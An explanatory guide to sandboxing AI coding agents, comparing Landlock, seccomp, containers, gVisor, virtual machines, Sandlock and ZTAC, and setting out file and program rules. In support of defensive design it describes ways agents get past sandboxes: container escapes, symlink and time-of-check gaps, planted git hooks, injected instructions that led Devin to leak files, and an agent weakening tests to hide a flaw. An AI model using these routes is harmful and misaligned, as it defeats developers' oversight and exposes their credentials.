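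Under process rules, the agent's programs run directly on the host, and the host's kernel blocks some of their requests. On Linux, Landlock controls access to files and network ports. Any process can restrict itself this way without administrator rights (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). It can add restrictions later but never remove one, and the processes it starts inherit them. Landlock's network rules cover port numbers, not hosts, so they can allow web traffic and block email, but they cannot allow the package mirror while blocking other websites.

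Seccomp, also part of Linux, filters the system calls themselves. When a program opens a file, the filter receives only the memory address of the file's name and cannot look up the name. Seccomp can therefore block a whole type of request but not access to one particular file. It is mainly useful for closing off parts of the kernel that a program never needs, so that the program can't exploit any flaws in them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes it as a tool for sandbox developers, not a sandbox in itself.

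On macOS, Seatbelt applies a profile of file and network rules to a process. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes an open-source runtime that uses Seatbelt on macOS and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. The runtime sends network traffic through a proxy that allows only listed domains.

Process rules barely slow a program down, but they are hard to write well for an agent. gVisor's developers, whose open-source sandbox works differently, note that it can be extremely difficult to define a reliable policy for previously unseen programs. Because an agent may run almost anything, general rules have to leave much of the kernel accessible, and a flaw in the accessible part exposes the host.

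A container gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network. Its programs still send their system calls to the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose the host. The container's strength also depends heavily on its configuration. Anthropic's guide recommends running the container as an ordinary user, removing special kernel privileges, making its system files read-only and allowing network access only through a proxy. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that, in 2026 tests by the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, leading models escaped from containers with known configuration mistakes or published vulnerabilities but found no new flaws.

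A user-space kernel such as gVisor sits between the agent and the host's kernel. gVisor is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux and handles the system calls of everything in its sandbox. For example, when a sandboxed program requests its process ID, gVisor returns it from its own table without involving the host. For some other requests, gVisor calls the host's kernel, using only a limited set of system calls. gVisor's developers argue that an attacker would have to exploit both kernels to escape, and the two share no code. The drawback is that sandboxed programs cannot use any Linux feature that gVisor has not reimplemented.

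A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, and software called a hypervisor uses processor features to keep it separate from the host. A flaw in the inner kernel doesn't directly expose the host, because the attacker also needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in the software that imitates devices such as disks. According to Anthropic's guide, this software varies in quality, so a virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor. Ordinary virtual machines also have to boot a full operating system and reserve memory in advance. Firecracker, a stripped-down alternative, can reduce the boot time to under 125 milliseconds and the extra memory to less than 5 MiB per virtual machine.

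Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give approximate start-up times for all four kinds. The table combines them with the other costs.

| Boundary | Shared with the host | What a flaw would expose | Start-up | Running speed | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules | The kernel and any files the rules allow | A kernel flaw exposes the host; a loose rule exposes whatever it covers | About 6 ms (Sandlock) to 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Close to normal | Common tools work once the rules allow their temporary files |
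| Container | The kernel and any shared folders | A kernel flaw or bad configuration exposes the host | About 300 ms (Docker without administrator rights) | Low overhead | Wide, but each container needs a prepared image |
| gVisor | A restricted part of the kernel and any shared folders | A flaw in gVisor exposes only that restricted part; the attacker needs a second flaw to take the host | About 200 ms | Normal for computation; much slower for some file work | Lacks any Linux feature that gVisor has not reimplemented |
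| Virtual machine | The hardware, the hypervisor and any shared folders | A flaw in the inner kernel exposes the virtual machine; a hypervisor flaw exposes the host | About 100 ms (Firecracker); longer for a full desktop system | High overhead, by Anthropic's rating | Runs a full Linux kernel, but usually needs hardware support |

The start-up times are only a rough guide, since Wang and Zheng's own benchmark covers just Sandlock and Docker. The order, which has gVisor starting faster than an ordinary container, is also misleading. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the start-up time in its tests to Docker, which launched the containers in both cases.

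Start-up time matters most when the harness creates a new sandbox for every command. An agent that runs 40 commands a minute would spend 12 seconds of that minute starting containers if each took 300 milliseconds, but about a quarter of a second if each took 6 milliseconds. If one container or virtual machine lasts for the whole job, it starts only once.

gVisor's running cost depends on what the program does. Computation runs at full speed because gVisor does not intervene in it, but system calls take longer. In a benchmark from gVisor (2021), a very simple call took 62 nanoseconds on ordinary Linux and 236 with a common kernel protection switched on. The same call took 830 nanoseconds in the gVisor mode that uses the processor's virtualisation features. That makes gVisor either 13 or 3.5 times slower, depending on the baseline. An older mode took 6,249 nanoseconds, but gVisor has since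 replaced it with a faster default.

Anthropic's guide estimates that simple calls take about twice as long under gVisor, and that programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. The second estimate matters more for coding agents, because installers and test suites often handle thousands of small files. A team considering gVisor should first time its own test suite under it.

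### Sandlock: confinement without administrator rights

Coding agents run many short commands on developers' own machines, often without administrator rights. Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for this situation. Sandlock gives Landlock and seccomp the rules that can be settled before the program starts, such as which directories it may read, so that the kernel can enforce them at full speed. A supervisor, which is a separate process outside the sandbox, handles decisions that depend on what the program does as it runs.

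When the harness runs a command, Sandlock creates a child process. The child applies the Landlock rules and the seccomp filter to itself, then waits for the supervisor to be ready before starting the command, so no untrusted code runs unsupervised. If the command tries to connect to a host, seccomp pauses the call and notifies the supervisor, which copies the destination address and checks the copy against the allowlist. If the address is on the list, the supervisor makes the connection itself using the copy, because another part of the program could change the original address after the check.

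The harness can also tighten the policy during a job, for example by withdrawing network access when the test runner starts, as the parser policy requires. Wang and Zheng advise using a program's name only as a signal for such changes, since the name does not prove what the program does. Sandlock can also hold file changes in a separate layer until the harness accepts or discards them.

In their tests, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. They also tested Redis, a database that makes many system calls. It handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock, 75,500 with no sandbox, and about 76% of the unsandboxed rate under Docker. Sandlock adds more overhead to network traffic when its supervisor has to handle each message. A small exchange took 55 microseconds under Sandlock, compared with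 20 with no sandbox and 19 under Docker. This would barely slow an agent down, because a single call to a language model takes at least 100 milliseconds.

Python, make, Node.js and the test runner pytest ran unmodified once the policy allowed their temporary directories. This is encouraging for the parser job, but Wang and Zheng have not yet studied compatibility systematically.

The evidence on security is thinner. Sandlock passed ten checks that it blocked forbidden actions and allowed permitted ones, but nobody in these tests tried to break it. Wang works for Multikernel, the company behind Sandlock, and the sandbox's roughly 7,000 lines of code are new. Anthropic found that established hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor held up across its products, but the parts it had built around them had flaws. A new sandbox needs outside scrutiny before a team relies on it against determined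 attackers.

Wang and Zheng note that Sandlock depends on the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can defeat it. Its memory limit counts the memory a program requests through certain system calls, which catches a faulty program more reliably than a hostile one. For hostile code from several customers on one machine, they recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine such as Firecracker.

Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and by default refuses to start on older kernels. Salaün instead recommends that applications using Landlock apply whatever restrictions the kernel supports and continue without the rest. This suits a developer hardening a program that must run everywhere, but for an agent it can mean failing open, or running without protection when the protection cannot start. Multikernel's *sandlock Go SDK* (2026) has optional settings that let Sandlock run on older kernels with weaker protection.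 A team should leave them off unless it has checked which restrictions it would lose.

### What goes inside

The team must also decide whether to confine only the agent's commands, the whole harness, or the local MCP servers too. Pirch and colleagues conclude that sandboxing is effective only if every relevant effect passes through the sandbox. They found that IronClaw, an agent designed for security, sandboxes tools it calls directly but not those it calls through an MCP server. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the entire agent in a sandbox, and they conclude that this design resolves most of their concerns.

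If the harness runs outside the sandbox, it also reads untrusted files with the user's full rights. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities of this kind in Claude Code. In the most direct case, the harness acted on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed all three by delaying such steps until the user agrees.

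Anthropic's guide places the whole harness inside the boundary in every arrangement it compares. The network policy must therefore allow the harness to reach the model. A proxy outside the sandbox can add the credential to each request, so the agent never holds it.

Anthropic uses three designs for its own products. Claude.ai, its chat service, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The code cannot reach the user's computer, so the boundary mainly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another. The drawback is that Claude cannot work directly with files on the user's machine.

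Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine and sandboxes commands with Seatbelt or bubblewrap. This is fast, but a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the limits to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval could let a command run without those limits. The design therefore relies on users who can judge a shell command.

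Anthropic could not assume this of users of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, so it put Cowork in a virtual machine that can access only a configuration folder and a workspace folder the user chooses. Credentials stay in the host's password store. A compromised agent could still damage the workspace, so the user's choice of folder matters as much as the virtual machine.

At first, Cowork's agent loop, the part of the harness that calls the model and runs its tool requests, was also inside the virtual machine. No outside process had the authority to grant exceptions, so an injected instruction could not use one to lift the limits. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable and could not help the user find the problem. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside. It considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine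 still controls which files and network the agent's code can access. That is reasonable for the code, but the loop now handles untrusted text on the host, so flaws in the loop matter more than before.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because they were harder to audit inside it, updates to the virtual machine could break them, and some needed access to programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow. But the virtual machine no longer limits what the servers can do, so approving one that can read the whole disk may give the agent the same access. gVisor's *Security Model* similarly notes that an attacker who can exploit a service on the host does not need to escape the sandbox.

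### What security staff can no longer see

Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which looks for signs of attack in the programs on staff computers. Corporate security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software could not monitor activity inside it. Cowork ran in a virtual machine, which the software could detect only as a single process. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. An agent could finish sending data out before anyone reads the log.

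gVisor has a similar drawback. The host's process list does not show the programs inside the sandbox, and according to gVisor's *Resource Model*, inspecting the network also requires entering it. gVisor has a monitoring feature that can help detect intrusions, so a team can regain some visibility if it sets this up before deployment.

Process rules hide the least, because the agent's commands remain ordinary processes on the host, but the log of refused requests may still be incomplete. By default, Landlock records refusals only for the program that applied the rules to itself. If a launcher applies the rules and then starts Python, the log omits Python's refused requests unless the launcher turns that logging on. Salaün warns that this can flood the log when programs often exceed their limits. It is therefore best to turn it on after the trial runs, once the policy fits the job and a refusal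 is unusual enough to investigate.

### Choosing for two jobs

Process rules are probably strong enough for the parser job, because the code belongs to the team, the libraries come from an approved list, and the job runs on one developer's machine. The most likely failures are that the agent follows an injected instruction or that a test opens a file it should not, and process rules can limit both. They would not stop a malicious library from attacking the kernel. If the developer's machine holds production keys, a team may decide that even a small chance of such an attack is too much and use a virtual machine instead.

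The whole harness should run inside the boundary. A small launcher outside the boundary can apply the rules before the harness reads anything from the repository. Landlock suits this arrangement because its rules accumulate. An outer set limits the harness to the repository, the Python installation and a temporary directory, and a stricter set is added while the tests run. Landlock cannot filter connections by host, so the team also needs a proxy, or a supervisor like Sandlock's, to limit destinations.

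The job needs no local MCP servers, so the harness should not load any. If a person approves an unlisted library, the launcher can run the installation step with the extra permission.

An agent that analyses suspected malware or runs programs from strangers needs a stronger boundary, because the team should expect some of that code to attack the kernel. Process rules and ordinary containers leave too much of the host's kernel exposed to such code. The team should run each job in a new virtual machine, with no credentials inside, and destroy it afterwards. The virtual machine should have no network connection, or only a channel to a proxy on the host. With Firecracker, the start-up delay is trivial compared with the analysis time.

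In this case, the harness should run outside the virtual machine that holds the hostile code. Code that took control of the virtual machine could also control a harness inside it and falsify the results. The harness still processes output from hostile code, so it needs its own boundary and should not use MCP servers that can reach the host's files. The most important limits should also be enforceable from outside the virtual machine. In Cowork's original design, only two of the six isolation mechanisms would still have worked if an attacker had full control of the virtual machine, and Anthropic relied mainly on those two.

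gVisor is a good alternative when the hardware does not support virtual machines or when a service must fit many small jobs onto one computer, provided the code runs correctly on it. With either choice, hostile code can still use anything the sandbox contains. gVisor's developers therefore advise running different customers' work in separate sandboxes.

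## Restricting files

File rules limit what a mistaken or hijacked agent can learn and what it can damage. Each rule must specify which files it covers and what the agent may do with them, and both are harder to specify correctly than they seem.

### Reading, writing, deleting and executing

An operating system can separately grant the rights to read a file, write to it, delete it, and run it as a program. Many tools restrict writing first, because that protects the computer from damage. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write only to the current project but can read almost the whole computer, according to Anthropic's guide *Sandboxing*.

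In the parser job, this default would let a test copy the developer's cloud credentials into a file on the new branch, and the agent could then push them without breaking any write rule. The policy therefore needs to restrict reads too. Claude Code's settings let a user block reads of the home directory but allow reads of the project inside it. Some tools need a start-up file from the home directory, and NVIDIA suggests allowing such reads only while the sandbox starts.

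The rule must also cover every route to the file. Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's built-in file tools run outside it and follow separate permission rules. Anthropic warns that blocking a read in the sandbox settings does not stop the built-in Read tool. According to IT guidance from the University of Vermont, the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. Running the whole harness inside the boundary avoids this problem.

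On Linux and macOS, a program can sometimes delete a file that it cannot write to, because deleting a file means changing the directory that lists it. A ban on deletion keeps a file in place but doesn't protect its contents, because an agent that may write to the file can still erase the text.

Anthropic suggests giving a container temporary folders from which the system will not execute programs, so the agent cannot save a compiled program there and run it. This does little against scripts, because Python only needs permission to read a script to run it.

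### Mounting a few folders or filtering all of them

A team can restrict file access by mounting or by filtering. Mounting makes only chosen host folders visible inside the sandbox. Filtering leaves the full file system visible and checks each request against a list.

The difference matters most when the policy's author forgets something. If a new tool stores a login token in an unusual folder, a mount excludes it, whereas a filter that blocks only known secrets leaves it exposed. A mistake with mounts usually omits a file the job needs, so the job breaks and somebody notices.

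A filter that refuses everything unlisted gives much the same protection as a mount. According to NVIDIA, the policy for its OpenShell runtime lists read-only and read-write paths, the kernel refuses all others, and nobody can change the lists without destroying the sandbox. Claude Code's filter is more flexible and therefore easier to weaken. It combines lists from administrators, users and projects, and a rule that allows a read overrides one that blocks it, so a project's settings can reopen a folder that an administrator closed. Administrators can prevent this by turning on an option that ignores read permissions set by users and projects.

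Mounts can also carry different rights, and Anthropic offers three kinds in Cowork. Read-only mounts suit reference material, and read-write mounts suit folders the agent is there to change. Read-write mounts without deletion suit shared documents that the agent may edit but should not remove. Another option is an overlay, which holds the agent's changes in a separate layer until a person has inspected them. Sandlock can do this.

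None of these protects a secret inside a folder the agent can read. Project folders often contain passwords in `.env` files, private keys and package registry tokens. NVIDIA lists plain-text secrets among four failures that recurred in the agents its red team assessed over six months. Anthropic suggests copying only the necessary source files into the sandbox. If the files are in a git repository, the team should also check its history, since a password deleted in a later commit remains in the earlier ones.

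### Why a path name is a weak thing to authorise

Most file rules name a path, such as `.env` in the project folder, but several paths can lead to the same file. A symbolic link is a small file that redirects to another path. A hard link is a second name for the same file, with nothing to mark either name as the original. On macOS, which ignores capitalization in file names by default, `.ENV` opens `.env`.

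If software checks only the requested name and the system then follows a link, an agent can reach a file that the rule was meant to protect. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), an entry in its database of software flaws, describes this failure in Claude Code, which could read a file the user had forbidden through a link it was allowed to open. The fix is to follow all links first and then check the final path. Anthropic gives the same advice for mounts, because a link inside an authorised folder can point outside it.

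Even if the harness follows links before checking a path, the file system can still change between the check and the use. Suppose the harness confirms that a folder in the repository is an ordinary folder, and a process left over from an earlier test then replaces it with a link to the developer's home directory. The harness opens the path it approved and reads a file it would have refused. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. To close it, the harness must confirm that the file it has opened is the one it approved.

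### *Names Are Not Objects*

In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) argues that many published attacks on coding agents work because a check approves a name and a later step connects that name to a different object. In one case from July 2026, six coding assistants wrote through a project file that was a link into the user's home directory, and their approval prompts showed only the link's name. Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), bases its approval decision on the object itself and then confirms that it is using that object.

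ZTAC's threat model assumes that an attacker already controls the model, the harness and any code the agent runs, knows the policy, and may have planted files in the repository beforehand. ZTAC trusts the kernel and its sandbox, the policy's author, the human reviewer, and a separate program called the broker. The threat model excludes attacks on the kernel, secrets encoded in permitted traffic, agents that persuade the reviewer, and existing files that the developer's tools would run anyway.

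The agent runs in a sandbox called a cell, where it can only send signed requests to the broker. It cannot open project files, start other programs or use the network. When the agent requests to read a file, the broker first follows any links and rejects the request if the resulting path is outside the project. It then applies the policy to that path, ignoring case. It also records the file's inode number, which identifies the file on its disk whatever its name. If the file has more than one hard link, the broker requests approval, because it cannot determine the file's other names.

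To open the file, the broker starts at the project folder and moves down one folder at a time, refusing to follow any link. It then compares the opened file's inode number with the one it recorded and refuses the file if they differ. To write, it creates a new file and moves it into place, which replaces any link there instead of following it.

When the policy requires approval, the reviewer sees the real target, so a request for `config.txt` that leads to `.env` appears as a request to read `.env`. The approval covers that agent, that exact request and that object. The agent can use it only once, within ten minutes.

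The broker also starts programs for the agent, in a Seatbelt sandbox built from the same file rules. These programs cannot start others, so they cannot leave one running to swap a folder during a later request. In ten trials, the folder swap succeeded every time when Commey removed both this ban and the folder-by-folder check, and never when either remained.

Commey compared ZTAC with simpler arrangements on 74 scripted attacks, including replays of ten publicly disclosed incidents. Each test checked the real outcome, such as whether a secret had reached a server.

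| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded (of 74) | Replayed incidents that succeeded (of 10) | Ordinary operations completed (of 46) | Longer workflows completed (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74 | 10 | 46 | 7 |
| Tool allowlist | 66 | 10 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 6 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 0 | 43 | 4 |

The command sandbox performed poorly mainly because it let programs read any file, had no special rules for sensitive files in the project, and left the harness unconfined. ZTAC blocked 58 attacks and held 14 for review. The two attacks that succeeded sent a disguised secret to a permitted address, which a file rule cannot prevent once the agent has the secret. The result depended heavily on human review, since 18 more attacks succeeded when Commey removed the approval step and let sensitive requests run.

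These figures don't predict how ZTAC would do against new attacks. Commey wrote both the system and the attacks, tested on one small Python project, and imitated commercial sandboxes without running them. The strongest evidence for the argument may be the eight flaws Commey found in ZTAC, seven of which were mismatches between names and the objects they referred to. In one, a reviewer approved a link to a harmless certificate, the agent redirected the link to `.env`, and the approval still applied. Commey fixed all eight but reports that extending the tests kept revealing new aliases.

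ZTAC adds little delay. A request that does no work takes 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker saves a record to disk to prevent replays. A short Python program takes 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0. The loss of function is more serious. The three workflows that failed were creating a Python virtual environment (a project's private set of libraries), running a build that starts another program, and using a git command that commits every edited file at once. Many build tools start other programs, so more workflows could fail in a real project than in these tests. The 46 ordinary operations also produced eight approval prompts.

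The guarantees also do not cover changes that the developer's own editor makes to a file while the broker is handling it. An approval for a merge or reset does not record all of the repository's relevant state. The prototype runs only on macOS, and nobody has yet tested it with an ordinary coding agent.

### Files that run later

A permitted write can cause harm after the agent has finished, because many programs run commands that they find in files. Git runs hooks, which are commands attached to events such as a commit. Some editors run tasks when a user opens a folder, and coding agents also have hooks. If the agent writes one of these files inside its sandbox, a program outside the sandbox may later run the commands with all the developer's rights, which makes that program a confused deputy. Eight of Commey's attacks used this method, and all eight succeeded against the command sandbox.

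The usual defence is a list of files the agent may not change. Anthropic says its open-source sandbox runtime blocks writes to git's hooks and to several agent settings and shell start-up files in the project's main folder. It also blocks writes to git's configuration file unless the user allows them.

A list of protected files must include files that do not exist yet. *CVE-2026-25725 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, reports that Claude Code's Linux sandbox once left a settings file unprotected if it was missing at start-up. Code inside the sandbox could create the file and add hooks that would later run on the host with the user's rights. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2.

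The list must also match how other programs recognise their files. Git accepts any folder that contains certain files as a repository, and editors recognise virtual environments in a similar way. Commey's rules therefore protect the file that makes a folder runnable, whatever the folder is called, but such rules cover only the programs their author knows about.

### Settings that ran before the user agreed

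A harness can make the same mistake with files that were in the project before the agent started. Coding agents usually prompt the user to confirm that they trust a folder, because a stranger may have written its settings. In the most direct of the flaws that Anthropic fixed, Claude Code read the settings before showing this prompt. If a developer downloaded a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository's settings file defined a hook, the stranger's command ran before the prompt appeared.

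Anthropic fixed this by waiting to parse or execute the project's settings until the user accepts the trust prompt. Deferring execution alone would not be enough, because settings can change what the harness does without running a command. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which Claude Code read its permission mode from the repository's settings before deciding whether to show the trust prompt, so a malicious repository could turn the prompt off.

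The deferral must also cover programs the harness starts. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), checking the version of the package manager Yarn could run code, because Yarn loaded the project's configuration first. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

Consent solves only part of the problem. A developer who trusts a folder so they can read its code may not realise that the folder's hooks will run too. The agent may also change the settings after the user has agreed, and the harness would then act on settings the user never saw.

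### NVIDIA's rule on configuration files

NVIDIA's red team forbids the agent to change any application's configuration files, inside the project or elsewhere, even with the user's approval. A person must edit them by hand. The rule covers hooks, start-up commands for local MCP servers, and files of standing instructions for the agent. NVIDIA notes that hooks and server start-up commands often run outside the sandbox, and that a malicious hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who downloads the repository.

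The rule also blocks useful work. The agent could not write the project's instruction file, connect a new MCP server or set up an editor task, even if a developer asked it to. If the team applied the rule to git's configuration, some routine git commands would fail, because git uses that configuration to record which remote branch a local branch follows. Commey's less strict policy lets a reviewer approve changes to editor and agent settings. One of the four workflows ZTAC completed was an approved change of this kind.

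NVIDIA's version is the better choice for files that control the agent or its boundary, since one careless approval could remove the other limits. The agent can still propose new settings as text, which the developer copies in by hand. Approval is more reasonable for a build script relevant to the task, provided the reviewer reads the change itself. Commey concedes that no file rule can determine whether an edited test or build script is safe, and the edited file will run the next time somebody builds the project.

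### File rules for the parser job

The agent should work on a fresh copy of the repository made for this job, which leaves out any untracked `.env` file on the developer's machine. The file rules could then be as follows.

| Files | What the agent's processes may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parser and its tests | Read, write, create and delete | The fix requires it, and git can restore earlier versions |
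| The rest of the source code | Read | The agent needs to see how other code uses the parser |
| Build automation's instructions, security tests, editor settings and agent settings | Read; never create or change | Other programs obey these files, often with wider rights |
| Git's own data | Record new commits; never change hooks or configuration | Git could otherwise run the agent's commands outside the boundary |
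| Installed libraries | Write during the install step; read and execute afterwards | A test could otherwise plant code in a library for a later run |
| Python and the system's libraries | Read and execute | The tests need them, and other programs on the machine use them |
| One temporary folder | Read and write, but not execute; the launcher empties it at the end | Tests need working space, but leftovers could affect later jobs |
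| The developer's home directory and all other files | Nothing | They include credentials and start-up files |

On Linux, Landlock can enforce most of this, but it cannot exclude a single file from a folder it grants access to. The launcher can protect such files by using bubblewrap to mount them read-only within the writable folders. If a protected file doesn't exist, the launcher should first create an empty one so that there is something to mount over.

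The separate copy also protects against delayed execution. Outside the boundary, the developer should never open the copy in an editor or run git in it, and should receive the fix only as a draft pull request. Git does not send hooks or local configuration with a branch, so anything the agent planted there disappears when the launcher deletes the copy. A branch can include editor settings and build scripts if they are part of the source code, so the reviewer should reject unexpected changes to them.

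The agent can still do harm inside the repository. It can hide a security flaw in the fix and weaken a test so that the flaw passes. It can read any secret left in the history, so before the job starts, the team should replace any keys found there. It can also ruin its own copy of the repository, though only the work done since the last push would be lost. The most serious remaining risk is that a test the agent edited runs with the reviewer's full rights when the reviewer tries out the branch. The reviewer should therefore run the tests under the same file rules as the agent.

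## Restricting programs, and making the limits follow every program the agent starts

File rules protect the developer's keys only if they apply to every program that could open those keys. In the parser job, the agent is allowed to run git, Python and the test runner, and each of these can start other programs or run code that the agent wrote. The team must therefore decide which programs may run and ensure that no program the agent starts has rights the agent lacks.

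### Why approving commands by name fails

Many harnesses keep a list of commands that the agent may run without asking, and check the name of each requested command against it. Checking the name can work for a program with one narrow function, but many development tools exist to run other code.

| Kind of program | What it can run once the harness approves it |
|---|---|
| Shell | Any commands in the line or script it receives |
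| Language interpreter | Any code it receives |
| Build tool | The commands in the project's build files |
| Test runner | The project's tests and every library they load |
| Package installer | The installation scripts inside packages |

The agent is allowed to edit the parser's tests, so approving the test runner also approves any code the agent puts in a test. If the team leaves out a transfer client (a program that sends files to other computers) when it writes the allowlist, a test can still start it, because the harness checks only the command that starts the test runner. NVIDIA's red team reports that attackers often bypass allowlists by calling a restricted tool through an approved one.

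Even if the team blocked the transfer client in every process, Python could still open a connection itself. Sandlock can inspect the name and arguments of each program as it starts, but Wang and Zheng warn that hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or write its own version. A malicious program can also have an approved name, and NVIDIA gives the example of a malicious copy of Python or Node.js in a folder of the user's own programs. The team can prevent this substitution by approving programs by their full path and denying the agent write access to the folders that contain them.

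Restricting a program's arguments helps when the program is simple, as with the network diagnostic that Claude Code once ran without asking. It is much harder with a shell, because the harness has to predict how the shell will interpret the text. Another thread could also change the arguments after the check, so Sandlock freezes everything that shares the program's memory before it reads them. If it cannot freeze everything, it refuses to start the program.

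Two attacks on Devin, a coding agent, depended little on any one tool. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how injected instructions led Devin to start a local web server that exposed its own files, then use a testing tool that makes a local port public. Both are ordinary development steps. They suggest limiting the testing tool to a safe range of ports, with settings that nobody can change from inside the sandbox, but concede that the right range may depend on the task. In the other attack, Devin could leak secrets through shell commands, its browser or the images it displayed, so removing one would have left the others.

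### NVIDIA's case for enforcement by the operating system

NVIDIA's red team concludes that checks in the harness are not enough for agents that run code. The harness can inspect a tool call before it starts, but it can't observe or control a separate process once that process is running. Operating-system rules apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started. This coverage matters more as agents increasingly write short scripts for single tasks, because nobody can list those scripts in advance.

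NVIDIA bases this argument on experience and does not measure the difference. Commey's tests give it some support, since fewer attacks succeeded when a command sandbox backed up the tool allowlist. Most attacks still succeeded, partly because the sandbox let programs read any file. Operating-system enforcement therefore applies the limits to every program the agent starts, but it does not help when the policy itself allows too much.

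A kernel rule can block all connections to the code host, but unlike a tool-call check, it cannot distinguish opening a draft pull request from merging one. Christodorescu and colleagues describe this as a problem of choosing the right level, since low-level rules are brittle and high-level rules may have nothing to enforce them. The harness should therefore check the meaning of the calls it can interpret, while the operating system limits what any process can reach.

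NVIDIA considers command lists redundant when the operating system enforces the right limits, but accepts that they may help if the sandbox is badly configured. These lists can also prevent honest mistakes. In the parser job, the launcher can use Landlock to block every program except git, Python and the helper programs they need. This keeps downloaded programs and unneeded tools from starting, but doesn't limit the code that Python runs.

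### The cascade rule

Limits have to accumulate as one program starts another. Suppose programs p₁ to pₙ run in sequence, each starting the next, and their own policies give them the rights R₁ to Rₙ. A right here pairs an action with a resource, such as reading the repository. If Eₙ is the set of rights the last program actually holds, the cascade rule requires

Eₙ ⊆ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

The last program may hold only the rights that appear in every set, even if Rₙ contains others. Lampson's transitivity rule requires a program called by a confined program to be confined too, and this condition makes the rule precise enough to check.

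In the following example, an agent starts a build tool, which starts a transfer client.

| Program | Rights in its own policy | Most it may hold under the cascade rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read and write the repository; contact the mirror | Read and write the repository; contact the mirror |
| Build tool | Read and write the repository; contact the mirror; read the home directory | Read and write the repository; contact the mirror |
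| Transfer client | Read the repository; read the home directory; contact any host | Read the repository; contact the mirror |

Without the cascade, the transfer client runs with all the rights in its own policy. It can read the developer's keys and send them to any host, although the agent could do neither. Each policy may have looked reasonable to its author, because build tools often keep settings in the home directory and a person using a transfer client expects to choose both the file and the destination.

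With the cascade, the client cannot read the home directory because the agent could not. It can contact the mirror, since "any host" includes it, but no other host. It cannot write to the repository because its own policy never allowed that. The client can still send the source code to the mirror, so the team must also limit what the mirror accepts.

The system has to apply the rule at every step, using the rights each program actually holds:

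E₁ = R₁, and Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ ∩ Rₖ for each later program.

The correct comparison is between the transfer client's policy and the build tool's effective rights, which no longer include reading the home directory. A common shortcut is to use the build tool's policy instead of its effective rights. Both policies allow reading the home directory, so the client would regain that right and could send the keys to the mirror.

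Restricting only the last program would also be a mistake. If the build tool kept its full policy, it could read a key and pass the text to the transfer client, which would not need to open the file. The cascade rule limits what programs may do, but it does not track the data they have received. Wang and Zheng acknowledge the same limit in Sandlock, which can connect two programs with different rights through a pipe, a channel that carries one program's output to the next. Sandlock keeps the second program from opening the first program's files, but it does not control what the first program sends.

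### How Linux passes limits to new programs

Landlock follows the cascade rule by design. Each new set of rules adds a layer to the existing ones, and a process can open a file only if every layer allows it. Salaün notes that the system's other access controls must allow it too, so Landlock can only remove rights. A process's descendants inherit its layers, so even a malicious build tool cannot start a program that escapes the agent's limits.

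A layer restricts only the kinds of access it declares. If the launcher's rules cover writing but not reading, every program can still read whatever the user can. The launcher should therefore declare every kind of access it needs to control for the job, and check that the kernel supports each one.

A process may have several threads, which run parts of the program at the same time. Older versions of Landlock restrict only the thread that applies the rules and whatever that thread later creates, so a harness that restricted itself after starting other threads could leave those threads unrestricted. Since version 8 of Landlock's interface, a program can apply the rules to all its threads at once. The parser job avoids the problem because a small launcher applies the rules before it starts the harness.

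A child process can gain rights from the program file it runs, because some Linux programs, such as sudo, run with the administrator's rights whoever starts them. Before an ordinary process can use Landlock, it must set a flag called `no_new_privs`, which stops it and its descendants from gaining rights this way. An administrator's process can skip the flag, but Salaün warns that a privileged program would then run under restrictions it does not expect and could become a confused deputy.

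Even with the flag set, an ordinary process may be able to create a user namespace, a separate view of the system's accounts in which it has all the administrator's special privileges. These privileges apply only inside the namespace, but they let the process use parts of the kernel that it could not otherwise reach. Version 12 of Landlock's interface can restrict both the creation of namespaces and the use of such privileges. Salaün advises restricting both, because restricting only one leaves more of the kernel exposed.

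The agent might also try to take over a program already running outside the sandbox. Landlock lets a sandboxed process attach a debugger only to processes in its own sandbox or in sandboxes nested within it. It can also block signals and certain local connections to outside processes, but only if the launcher requests these restrictions. Services that are already running do not inherit the agent's limits, so they need their own controls.

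Seccomp filters also pass to new processes. A process can add filters but cannot remove them, and if two filters return different results for a system call, the kernel applies the stricter one. Landlock and seccomp therefore suit an agent when nobody can predict which program it will start next, because the limits apply even if nobody has written a policy for that program.

### AppArmor: inherit, change profile or run unconfined

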